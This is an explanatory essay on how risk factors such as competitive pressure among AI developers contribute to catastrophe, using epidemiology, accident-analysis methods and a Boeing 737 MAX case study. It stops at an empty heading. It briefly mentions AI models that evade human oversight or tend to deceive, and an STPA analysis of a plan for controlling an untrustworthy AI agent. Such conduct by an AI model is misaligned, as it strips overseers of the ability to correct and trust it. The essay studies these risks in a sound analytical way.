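# Risk factors as indirect contributors to catastrophe, and how to attribute responsibility for them

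## What a risk factor is and how to recognise one

A risk factor is a condition that makes a harm more likely or more severe by acting through other events. Doctors use the term for smoking, high blood pressure and poor diet. Researchers who study catastrophes on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war have borrowed it for conditions such as hostility between great powers, weak public institutions, and competition among the companies that build artificial intelligence. Hostility, for example, can make someone more likely to release a virus or fire a warhead. A survey of the danger that covers only viruses and warheads therefore leaves out much of what determines whether anyone will use them.

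It is hard to measure how much a risk factor adds to the danger, because it works through other events. Responsibility is also hard to assign, since many people usually sustain the risk factor together. A loose definition makes both problems worse, and the definitions in use differ.

### The basic terms

In the textbook case of lung cancer, the hazard, meaning the source of danger that can itself do the harm, is the mixture of carcinogens in tobacco smoke, which damage the DNA of lung cells. The trigger, meaning the event that sets off a particular case at a particular time, is the mutation after which one cell starts to multiply unchecked. Doctors can almost never identify it. The habit of smoking is the risk factor, because it raises the probability of cancer by bringing the carcinogens to the lung day after day. A security factor lowers the probability or severity of the harm in the same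 indirect way. A high tobacco tax is a security factor because it works only by raising the price, which leads people to smoke less.

The same terms apply to competitive pressure, the expectation that an actor who takes more care will lose ground to rivals who take less. The hazard here might be an AI system that its makers cannot control, and the trigger might be its release or an instruction that sets it on a harmful course. Competitive pressure is a risk factor, rather than a hazard or trigger, because it raises the danger by changing what people do beforehand, such as how long they test. A law requiring every developer to pass the same outside test would be a security factor, because no company could gain time on its rivals by skipping it.

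### How something can contribute without being enough

Most smokers never develop lung cancer, and some people who have never smoked do, so smoking is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disease. In 1976, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman explained how it can nevertheless be a cause. Public health students still learn his explanation as the sufficient-component model.

A sufficient cause, in Rothman's sense, is a complete set of conditions that together produce a disease. Each condition is a component cause. Teachers draw the set as a pie and its members as slices. A disease has several such pies, and the same slice can appear in more than one. Suppose one person's cancer needs smoking, an inherited susceptibility and some other conditions that nobody has identified, another's needs smoking and years of asbestos dust, and a third's needs radon gas seeping into a cellar but no tobacco.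 Without smoking, the first two pies cannot be completed, but the third still can.

The three-developer example, an invented case, has the same structure. Three companies race to release powerful AI systems. A release is catastrophic if the system has a serious flaw, testing misses it, and containment (the measures that limit what the system can do once it is running) fails. Competitive pressure leads the companies to cut their tests short and skimp on containment, so both safeguards fail more often. The pressure does not put flaws into the systems.

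Some of the complete sets in this example include the pressure. The company stops testing after the second week, misses a flaw that would have shown up in the third, and containment then fails. Without the pressure, the company would have tested for a third week and the catastrophe would not have happened. Other sets are complete without the pressure. If no existing test could have found the flaw, and more time would not have fixed a fault in the containment, the catastrophe would have happened anyway. Someone who knows only that the pressure was present and that the catastrophe happened cannot tell which kind of case it was.

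Rothman's model also explains why a factor can look strong in one place and weak in another. A slice has a strong effect only where the other slices of its pie are common. In a town where everybody smoked, smoking would explain none of the difference between the sick and the well, and an investigator might attribute the disease entirely to inheritance. Similarly, if every company in an industry faces the same competitive pressure, comparing the companies would not reveal the effect of that pressure.

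The model leaves no room for chance, so it treats anything that looks random as a slice nobody has found yet. It covers whether a harm occurs but not how severe it is, though a risk factor may affect only severity. It also doesn't measure how large a factor's effect is.

### Ord's removal test and its relatives

The philosopher Toby Ord starts with the question of size. Ord studies existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its long-term potential, and the 2020 book *The Precipice* made precise an idea that had circulated loosely for years. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord described it as a second way of dividing up the same total risk. The usual way is by threat, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics or AI. The second is to ask how far the total would fall if a century without war between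 great powers were guaranteed. Ord's rough answer is a tenth. The war need not kill everyone for this to hold. It is enough that countries at peace would build fewer weapons and cooperate better against other threats.

Threats and risk factors can both be measured in percentage points of existential risk, so we can compare how much each contributes. Ord thought this a useful corrective, because people worried about extinction tended to see someone working on asteroids as a colleague and someone working on relations between the United States and China as an outsider, although asteroids contribute far less to the risk than those relations do.

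The reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines an existential risk factor as something that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and an existential security factor as something that decreases it. This one-line definition of a risk factor is too wide, because it would include an asteroid on a collision course, which the term isn't meant to cover. In the interview, Ord includes the missing condition that a risk factor acts indirectly.

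The same entry lists a 2020 paper on human extinction by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg as an analogue. They describe three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and the resilience that lets some people survive it. They define an underlying risk factor as an event or structural condition that may weaken these layers without itself posing an immediate threat of extinction. This definition helps an investigator decide where to look, which Ord's button does not. It fits less well when a condition adds new threats without weakening the defences, as when mutual fear starts a weapons programme that would otherwise not exist. In 2019, Tobias Baumann had already listed risk factors for s-risks, which are futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale.

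*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI into misuse by people, misalignment (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and systemic risks that arise as AI spreads through society. It also lists five "risk amplifiers": race dynamics, accidents, indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability. Most of these are conditions in the sense used here, but accidents are events that can lead to harm. In one of the paper's examples, a mistake at OpenAI flipped a sign in the training of a language model, so that the training rewarded the most offensive text the model could produce. The risk factor behind that accident would be a culture that tolerates hasty coding.

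The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that argues for an international halt to frontier AI, separates core risks from the factors that affect them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names four core risks: loss of control, misuse, war, and authoritarian lock-in. Racing, proliferation and dangerous new technology make these worse. Global cooperation, security against theft, the ability to slow down or halt, and alignment research reduce them, so they are security factors, though the paper doesn't use that term. The paper treats war as something to avoid for its own sake, whereas Ord treats it as the leading example of a risk factor.

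Risks and the factors that contribute to them become harder to tell apart as the lists grow. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic documents and identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources, where a source is a "causal or contributing factor" to the harm. They list "dangerous development races" as a source but include arms races in the risk category of security. They aimed to record what the literature says without judging whether any of the 50 sources is plausible, so an entry on their list shows only that somebody has proposed that source.

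### Where the official documents put competition

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. It defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and risk factors as properties or conditions that can increase the likelihood or severity of harm. The report gives the example of poor cybersecurity, which could make it easier for malicious people to obtain an AI system and misuse it.

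Competition would fit that definition, yet it has no heading in their chapter on risks. They take it up in the chapter on risk management, among the market failures: a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one, and countries face a similar trade-off. A reader who went through the chapter on risks and added them up would find no entry for competition, and would have to remember that it makes the safeguards in the later chapter weaker. That is a defensible arrangement, and close to how the pressure works in the three-developer example. (A Delphi survey, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions, goes the other way and lists competition as a risk in itself.)

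The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which guides companies that make general-purpose AI, separates risks from their sources more formally than any of the academic reviews. Companies following it always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It defines a "systemic risk source" as a factor that "alone or in combination with other factors" might give rise to such a risk, which is Rothman's idea in legal language. An appendix lists 37 sources. Fourteen are capabilities of the model, such as the ability to evade human oversight, and ten are its propensities, such as a tendency to deceive. The other thirteen concern the model's setting and include the level of human oversight, poor infrastructure security and the number of users.

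Competition between developers is not among the 37 entries. The list is open-ended, so a company may add it, but one that only worked through the existing entries would not consider it. The omission probably reflects whom the text addresses. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code in question, was drafted under the lead of independent experts. It describes the Code as a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act and assumes that only about five to fifteen companies would come under these obligations. Each company assesses its own model, but competitive pressure is a property of the group and does not show up in the examination of any one model. According to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, an earlier draft allowed sources of risk to include "actors and their intentions or activities", which would clearly have covered a rival's plans.

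The term "systemic risk" can also confuse readers because sources define it differently. In EU law, it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean a risk that arises from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from what a system can do.

### Causes and markers

Security studies has worked with lists of risk factors for longer than AI research has, but its lists, like all the others, mix causes with signs. The United Nations' *Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2014) sets out fourteen risk factors for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, each with indicators that an observer can check. Eight apply to all the crimes and six to particular ones. Some, such as weak state structures or the capacity to commit the crimes, are plausible causes. Others, such as signs of an intent to destroy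 a protected group, are evidence that something is already under way. The list also includes "triggering factors", which this report treats as separate from risk factors.

A list of risk factors that mixes causes with signs still works for early warning. An official deciding whether to send observers needs to know whether killing is likely, and a sign can indicate that as well as a cause can. The distinction matters to someone trying to make the killing less likely, because suppressing a sign does not reduce the risk.

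Statistical forecasting shows the difference more clearly. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of scholars funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency, searched decades of data for what distinguished stable countries from those about to fall into civil war or collapse. Jack Goldstone and colleagues published its best-known model in 2010. It uses only four variables: regime type, infant mortality, whether several neighbouring states are in armed conflict, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. The model identified countries heading for instability two years in advance with more than 80% accuracy.

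That model includes infant mortality because the rate tracks poverty, bad administration and many other conditions that are hard to measure directly. Few people think infant deaths bring down governments by themselves. If a vaccination campaign halved those deaths and left the government exactly as it was, the forecast for the country would improve, but its actual prospects might not. State discrimination, by contrast, gives people a reason to rebel. Both variables are in the same equation, and the accuracy of the forecast does not show whether a variable is a cause or only an indicator.

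A marker, then, is something that predicts the outcome without contributing to it. The distinction bears on attributable risk, the probability of catastrophe with the factor present minus the probability without it. That subtraction has two readings. One compares cases that happen to have the factor with cases that happen to lack it, and what it measures is prediction:

P(catastrophe | factor) − P(catastrophe | no factor)

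The other compares the same world with the factor put in place and with the factor taken out. Statisticians mark the intervention with the word "do":

P(catastrophe | do(factor)) − P(catastrophe | do(no factor))

The results can differ widely when another condition causes both the factor and the catastrophe, as poverty and bad government presumably do in Goldstone's data. Ord's button uses the version with "do". Any claim that reducing a factor would make the world safer must use that version too. For example, hurried releases by AI developers might predict trouble very well, but a rule that spaced them out would do little good if the companies, still just as afraid of one another, spent the extra weeks making their systems more capable.

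### Four tests, in order

The order of the tests matters because each relies on the answer to the one before. First, it must be clear what removing the factor would mean. This is reasonably clear for a century without great-power war, but not for a world without competitive pressure, which could be reached in many ways, of which abolishing competition is only the crudest. Grey and Segerie give the example of the drug industry, where companies race to market but seldom compete by cutting safety, because a regulator must approve each drug, lawsuits are ruinous, and doctors prefer medicines with a track record. These constraints remove most of the pressure to take less care while leaving the competition in place.

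What replaces the factor matters just as much. Barnett and Scher rate four courses that AI development might take against their four core risks.

| Course of development | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies compete under light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| One US government project | High | Low | High | High |
| Great powers threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
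| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

These are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour the halt, and nobody has measured any of them. They do show that we can't say what would happen if the companies stopped racing until we specify what they would do instead. Gathering development into one national project would largely end the race between American companies, and Barnett and Scher expect the risk of misuse to fall from high to low as a result. But they expect the risk of losing control to stay high and the risks of war and lock-in to grow, because an arms race between states would replace the one between companies.

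The next test is whether the candidate acts through other events. This separates a risk factor from a hazard, and the answer depends on the catastrophe being considered. A great-power war is mostly a risk factor for human extinction, because it would matter chiefly for what it led to, but it is a hazard in its own right if the catastrophe is the death of tens of millions. This explains why Ord's scheme differs from Barnett and Scher's, and neither need be wrong. Something can also be both a hazard and a risk factor. Ord gives climate change a small chance of destroying humanity's prospects directly, and also counts it as a stress on governments and international relations that reduces their capacity to deal with other dangers.

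The investigator then has to name the hazards that the factor affects. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, inferred the reason from Ord's remarks. Even a factor with a convincing mechanism adds little risk if the hazard it affects is tiny, so the most important factors will be those that affect the largest hazards. Racing meets this test, at least in theory. Grey and Segerie link it to all three of their categories, arguing that it puts powerful systems within reach of malicious people before adequate security exists, leaves less time for alignment research and testing, and brings AI into critical infrastructure before society has adapted. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The three-developer example covers only the effect on testing and a similar effect on containment.

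The last step is to check whether the condition raises or lowers risk overall, since it may worsen one hazard and reduce another. Even hostility between great powers could lower overall risk. In the sabotage row of the table, it keeps AI development slow because each side threatens to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher rate loss of control and misuse lower in this scenario than under light regulation, but war higher. They doubt that such a standoff would be stable. If it were, hostility would be a risk factor or a security factor depending on the size of each change, and ratings of high, mid and low are too coarse to determine which.

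### The objection that everything qualifies

Good schools, honest courts, a free press and low unemployment probably all lower risk and so would count as security factors under these tests, while their absence would count as a risk factor. If nearly every feature of a society affects its chance of surviving the century, the label "risk factor" seems to distinguish nothing.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the idea of a risk factor was "a dangerous observation". People who care about existential risk might take it as permission to work on things that everyone already thinks important, such as education, and drift away from neglected problems where one more person makes a difference. The factor they chose might be small. It might be large, but affected by so many things that any one contribution makes almost no difference. Or there might be no way to work on it that targets the catastrophe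 in particular. Koehler added that people might find a link to catastrophe in whatever they had wanted to do anyway. Ord agreed, and described a trade-off in which the field is too insular without the concept but effort "gets too diffuse" with it.

A stricter definition of "risk factor" would not help much, because many conditions do affect the chance of catastrophe and it would wrongly exclude most of them. It is better to concede the objection and accept that the term applies widely. A condition is a risk factor if it has some effect on some hazard through other events, but it deserves attention only if that effect is large enough to matter and there is a point at which someone could intervene. Ord's test measures the size of the effect but not whether anyone could intervene, so a factor can score well on it and still be a poor thing to work on.

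By that standard, competitive pressure among AI developers is a better candidate than education. There are few companies at the frontier, and an outsider could in principle inspect the steps through which the pressure is supposed to act: shorter tests and weaker containment.

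## Tracing the path from the factor to the catastrophe

Anyone who says that competitive pressure could lead to a catastrophe is claiming that a series of steps connects the two, and the simplest way to examine the claim is to draw the steps. The analyst writes the catastrophe at the bottom of a page and works upward, asking at each point what would have to happen just before. Each box holds an event or a condition, and each arrow stands for a claim that one thing makes another more likely. For the three-developer example, the drawing is short:

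competitive pressure → shorter tests → testing misses the flaw

competitive pressure → less spent on containment → containment fails

serious flaw + testing misses it + containment fails → catastrophe

The diagram has no arrow from the pressure to the flaw, which implies that the pressure does not directly contribute to the flaw. If hurried engineers also build worse systems, the diagram is missing that arrow.

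Evidence for one arrow does not support the next. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the route to an existential outcome into stages, which include the first real-world effects, their spread, the failure of intervention and the failure of recovery, and they hold that every arrow needs its own empirical or theoretical argument. A study showing that rivals shorten their tests would support the start of the first line above, but it would not show whether longer tests would have found anything.

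Safety engineers have drawn such paths for decades, mostly after accidents. Their methods differ in what the analyst looks for.

### Holes in the defences

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, compared the defences around a dangerous operation to a row of slices of Swiss cheese. Each defence, such as training, alarms or physical barriers, has holes, and harm follows when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, the slips and violations of people at the controls, which take effect almost at once. Others come from latent conditions, weaknesses that designers, managers or regulators introduced long before, such as understaffing or an alarm that sounds so often that operators ignore it.

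An investigator using Reason's model lists the defences that should have stood between the hazard and the harm, and finds out whether each one was missing or how it failed. The investigator then asks what made each failure or absence likely on the day, and which earlier decision in the organisation created those circumstances.

The model suits a risk factor that weakens safeguards. In the three-developer example, testing and containment are the slices, and competitive pressure is a latent condition that widens the holes in both. When one condition weakens all the slices, their failures are not independent (engineers call this common-cause failure), but drawing the slices separately can lead an analyst to assume that they are. The model also shows the safeguards at a single moment, so it doesn't explain why holes grow. Like Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's three layers of defence, it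 has no obvious place for a factor that creates a new danger.

### Drift towards the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen tried to explain why the holes grow. He observes that every job leaves people some freedom in how to do it, within three boundaries. Past one the company goes bankrupt, past another the workload becomes unbearable, and past the third the work stops being safe. Managers push away from bankruptcy and workers push away from excess effort, and both pushes lead towards the safety boundary. People also keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movements of molecules in a gas. Together with the two pushes, these variations produce a steady drift towards the safety boundary. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but only while it lasts.

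People seldom notice the drift, because a well-designed system has several defences. Someone who skips one check sees nothing go wrong, since the other checks still work. Whether the shortcut is safe depends on which checks other departments have skipped, and the people taking it can't see that.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The causal tree for the accident includes a shipyard that added heavy equipment, truck companies that routinely overloaded their vehicles, and excess passenger numbers. It also includes managers who put the crew under time pressure and transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the crew had to dock differently. Each decision-maker was trying to save money or time in one part of the business. An investigator could easily see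 afterward how the decisions combined, but the people making them could not see it at the time.

Rasmussen and Inge Svedung developed the AcciMap to draw such a history. Its six levels run from government policy at the top, through regulators, local government and company planning, to people's actions and then the equipment and surroundings. The investigator puts each decision or event at its level and connects them. One of Rasmussen's maps covers a tanker truck that went off the road and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. Snow, a narrow road and a ruptured tank are near the bottom. Higher up are the transport schedule, the road-maintenance budget, the design rules for tanks and a box labelled "Competition & priorities".

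An AcciMap shows competitive pressure as a separate factor, with arrows leading to the decisions it influenced. The method works best for a factor that acts slowly through many ordinary decisions. It doesn't show which arrows matter most, and two investigators may draw different arrows for the same accident.

Rasmussen's evidence for drift also has limits. It includes court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, but no companies that faced the same pressure without an accident, so we can't tell from these cases how often drift ends badly. Chernobyl also fits the theory awkwardly, since a Soviet state power station hardly operated in what Rasmussen calls "an aggressive, competitive environment".

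### Gaps in control

Rasmussen thought of risk management as a control task, like keeping a chemical process within its limits. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a similar idea into a practical procedure. In her accident model, STAMP, harm occurs when the controls on a system fail to keep it within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as designed. The analyst draws a control structure in which commands pass down from lawmakers to regulators, managers, engineers and finally the machine, and feedback passes back up.

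STPA, the version for use before an accident, has four steps. First, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure. Third, they ask of each command when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they write scenarios that explain why someone might act in one of these unsafe ways.

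In the three-developer example, approving a release is one such command, and it is unsafe if managers give it before the tests are finished. In one scenario, the managers believe a rival will release next week, but the testers need another ten days. The analysts could then require a report from the testers before any release, and require somebody outside the race to enforce this.

CAST is the version used after an accident. Investigators ask which controls should have prevented the accident, what each person or body responsible for those controls did, and why those actions seemed reasonable at the time, given what the people knew and the pressures on them. The last question guards against hindsight, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was. The investigators then look for faults that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or a change in the market that nobody took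 into account.

STPA is the most useful of the three approaches before anything has gone wrong, because it produces specific requirements. It is weaker for competitive pressure because the analyst has to identify who is in control, and the pressure arises between companies that don't control one another. Unless the analyst includes a regulator or a treaty body that could restrain them all, the pressure appears only as something that distorts each company's decisions. STPA also gives no probabilities, so the analyst can't tell from a long list of scenarios which to worry about first.

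### Whether to look for a root cause

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that AI safety should not adopt many investigators' habit of looking for a root cause, the single failure that set off all the others. This search assumes that causes act one after another, but in complex organisations they also form loops. For example, a company might cut its tests, release sooner and alarm its rivals, who then cut their own tests, which gives the company a reason to cut again. A search for the first event in that loop would have no natural place to stop. They would rather ask how various factors contributed, including safety culture, the cost of safety features, the resources of safety teams, and competition, which can lead teams to cut corners or ignore troubling signs.

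An article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing adds that believing in a root cause gives investigators "an illusion of control". They usually focus on operator error or technical failure and overlook bad management and weak regulation. Rasmussen explains that operators are easy to blame because nobody follows every rule to the letter; civil servants can stage a strike by doing so. After any accident, an investigator can therefore find someone who broke a rule.

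Critics reply that identifying every contributing factor does not help anyone decide what to fix. If culture, budgets and laws contributed to every accident, every investigation would reach the same conclusion, and a manager who could afford only one repair would not learn which to choose. Reason came to suspect that the search for remote causes had gone too far, and asked how much organisational and societal factors add to our understanding of accidents.

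Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument has a similar drawback. They don't think researchers should have to show a direct link between their work and a particular failure. This allows useful work on safety culture, but it also lets almost any project count as safety research, much as Ord feared that almost any cause could count as work on existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika limit this problem by asking researchers to measure whether a method improves safety and whether it also makes AI systems more capable in general.

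Both sides have a point, and an analyst can satisfy both by drawing a broad causal diagram and then pruning it. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a textbook chapter on investigating failures, describes using counterfactual reasoning to separate causal factors from other influences on an incident. The analyst imagines removing one factor and asks whether the accident would still have happened. Someone choosing what to fix also needs a point at which to intervene. If competitive pressure itself offers none, the analyst should look further down the diagram for a causal link that somebody could break.

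### The kinds of path

A few kinds of path recur across very different fields. The most familiar is less time for checks, as in the three-developer example, where somebody decides to stop testing early. Another is the erosion of margins that Rasmussen described, in which small shortcuts that each look harmless shrink the safe distance without anyone making such a decision.

Pressure can also select for riskier designs or actors. Suppose one company insists on long tests, another doesn't, and customers and investors move to the faster one. The industry becomes more dangerous although neither company has changed its behaviour. An inspector who only asked each company whether it had relaxed its standards would miss the added danger, because both could truthfully say no.

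A factor can also block cooperation. Rivals may keep quiet about near misses that would have warned the others, or fail to agree on a limit that all of them want. Finally, a factor can weaken the response once harm has begun. For example, a government that fears losing trade may delay reporting an outbreak. The delay will probably make the outbreak more severe, even though the fear of losing trade did not make it more likely to start.

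The remedy depends on the path from the factor to the catastrophe. A law that set the length of tests would restore the time for checks, but companies could still choose a riskier design and test it for the full period.

### Rivals who fear each other

Scholars of international relations have studied blocked cooperation most closely. In 1950, John Herz used the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which states make one another less safe by trying to protect themselves, even if none of them wants war. One state arms because it is afraid. Its neighbour can't be sure that the weapons are for defence, so it arms too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid.

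Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that two conditions make the security dilemma most dangerous. One is that attacking is easier than defending, which makes waiting risky. The other is that weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence, so a peaceful state can't show that it is peaceful. Where defence is easier and looks different, states can protect themselves without frightening others. AI that finds flaws in software is hard to classify as offensive or defensive, because the same tool helps a country repair its own networks and break into another's.

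Some rivalries are not security dilemmas, because at least one government is planning a conquest and will treat its neighbour's restraint as an opportunity. The two kinds of rivalry are hard to tell apart from outside, and the remedy for one can make the other worse.

Historians of war also separate underlying causes from triggers. The usual example is 1914, when alliances, an arms race and rigid war plans had made Europe dangerous, and the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo set off the crisis that led to war. If some other incident would eventually have started the war anyway, preventing the assassination would only have postponed it. McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to President Lyndon Johnson, took this view of the attack on an American base at Pleiku that preceded the bombing of North Vietnam. He said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if this attack had not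 happened, another soon would have.

Rasmussen says much the same of industrial accidents, arguing that if a safety measure had removed the "root cause", another cause would very likely have set off the accident at some other time. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow has argued that 1914 was different. Europe had come through several crises without a general war, and the assassination removed a powerful opponent of war in Vienna and persuaded others to fight. On that view a trigger can be rare, and Europe might have avoided the war altogether if the archduke had lived.

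This disagreement matters for deciding what to work on. If triggers are common, preventing one delays the catastrophe only briefly, so the underlying condition is the better target. If suitable triggers are rare, preventing one could help as much as removing the condition, and might be far easier.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The three-developer example ends in a single disastrous release. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the general idea that existential catastrophes come as abrupt, large-scale events, and finds this idea in the work of both Nick Bostrom and Ord. The alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

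Kasirzadeh has in mind familiar disruptions such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation. Each is harmful in itself, and on the accumulative hypothesis each is also a risk factor, because it leaves society less able to withstand the next. The drawing needs loops to show this. For instance, disinformation can reduce trust in public institutions, which makes people less likely to believe those institutions' corrections. The final trigger might be a modest shock that a healthier society would have absorbed.

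Kasirzadeh's distinction helps explain why people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms often talk past one another. But the accumulative hypothesis is hard to test. Societies also repair themselves, so defenders of the hypothesis need to show that damage builds up faster than societies recover, and that beyond some point recovery fails. Kasirzadeh leaves locating that point to other work.

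### Pathway models of frontier AI

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to the most capable AI systems. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) examines six risks, including biological and other mass-casualty weapons, sudden and gradual loss of control, and geopolitical risk. For each, Chin identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart from one example scenario. For weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a weapons agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

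Chin treats the weapons path as linear and recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for risks that arise through feedback and cascades. Where a model's capabilities are relevant, Chin counts them as the hazard, which matches how AI companies already test their systems. Competition then has to be added to the chart as one of the other sources of risk, and an analyst who starts with the model can easily miss it, as with the EU's Code of Practice.

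In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published plan for keeping an untrustworthy AI agent under control, and reported that the method could find causes that less structured analysis might miss. Sienicki and Sienicki cover more ground in less detail. They include competitive deployment among their starting points, but give no probabilities and don't follow the standard engineering procedure for analysing failure modes. All of these studies concern catastrophes that haven't happened, so nobody can check their diagrams against a real accident, the way Rasmussen could with the ferry.

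### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which killed 346 people, allow a stricter test. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the path from Boeing's competition with Airbus to events in the cockpit. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on two dozen interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The evidence for some links in the path comes from internal emails and contracts, while other links rest on press reports or the staff's own judgement.

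The path begins in December 2010, when Airbus announced the A320neo, with new engines meant to cut fuel use by up to 15%. The next month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that Boeing would probably design a new aircraft and that it was hard to make a business case for putting new engines on the old 737. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, ordered 260 Airbus jets. It also agreed to buy 100 737s with new engines, a model that Boeing formally announced in August.

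Public statements establish this sequence. The committee relies on a *New York Times* account for the motive. It describes a telephone call in which American's chief executive warned Boeing that it was about to lose the business. The claim that competition changed Boeing's position is therefore an inference, but a strong one, because the change came within months. One industry analyst estimated that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion, compared with $3 billion for new engines.

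Boeing mounted the new engines further forward and higher on the wings because they were larger and the 737 sits close to the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Competition had therefore led Boeing to choose this design before anyone shortened a test.

Boeing also cut testing. An internal presentation from 2012 records that it cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics, and managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In 2013 they rejected an engineer's request for an additional airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost. These records are evidence that pressure led to fewer checks, but not that the missing hours would have exposed the danger in MCAS. There is some reason to doubt that they would have, because Boeing already had a warning.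 In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about this result.

The records are strongest on pilot training. Under a contract from December 2011, Boeing would have had to discount each aircraft it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Across Southwest's orders and options, the discount would have totaled between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In June 2013, Boeing employees warned in meeting minutes that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and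 they planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Within hours it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed, although the officials who approved the removal didn't know about the redesign. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

So documents link a commercial motive to the pilots' ignorance of MCAS. The connection to Airbus is less direct, because an airline with thousands of 737 pilots would want to avoid retraining them regardless of who else was selling aircraft.

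The most important link in this path, from production pressure to Boeing's design decisions, has the weakest evidence. MCAS acted on a reading from just one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An engineer asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could cause trouble, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with that design. It also failed to repeat its safety analysis after the 2016 redesign. The records establish these decisions better than the reasons for them. The committee lists production pressure separately from faulty assumptions, chiefly the assumption that pilots would cope with a malfunction. Hurry may have made the assumptions easier to accept, but that is an inference.

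Accident investigators have established the last steps of the path. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The aircraft had had the same fault on a flight the day before. That flight landed safely because a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the power to the controls that MCAS was moving. The captain didn't record that they had done this, so the next crew never learned of it.

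On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed with 157 people on board after false readings from a sensor activated MCAS four times. This supports Rasmussen's claim about triggers, since a second faulty sensor triggered the same kind of accident within five months of the first.

The second crash also followed a weakened response to the first. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In January Boeing argued that pilots needed only printed material about MCAS.

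Other causal paths on the map don't start with Airbus. The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees. Former staff told the committee that financial priorities had displaced engineering ones since Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Battery fires had grounded Boeing's 787 in January 2013, and federal investigators found inadequate oversight and flawed safety assumptions in that case too. A software error with no evident connection to competition disabled an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed on more than 80% of the 737 MAX fleet. Without the A320neo, Boeing would probably not have built this aircraft when it did, but it might well have made similar mistakes on another.

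Boeing's remedies interrupted the causal path close to the crashes. By 2020, it planned to have MCAS use both sensors and stop activating repeatedly, and it recommended simulator training for pilots. None of these remedies required any change in Boeing's competition with Airbus.

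## Testing whether competitive pressure raises the danger

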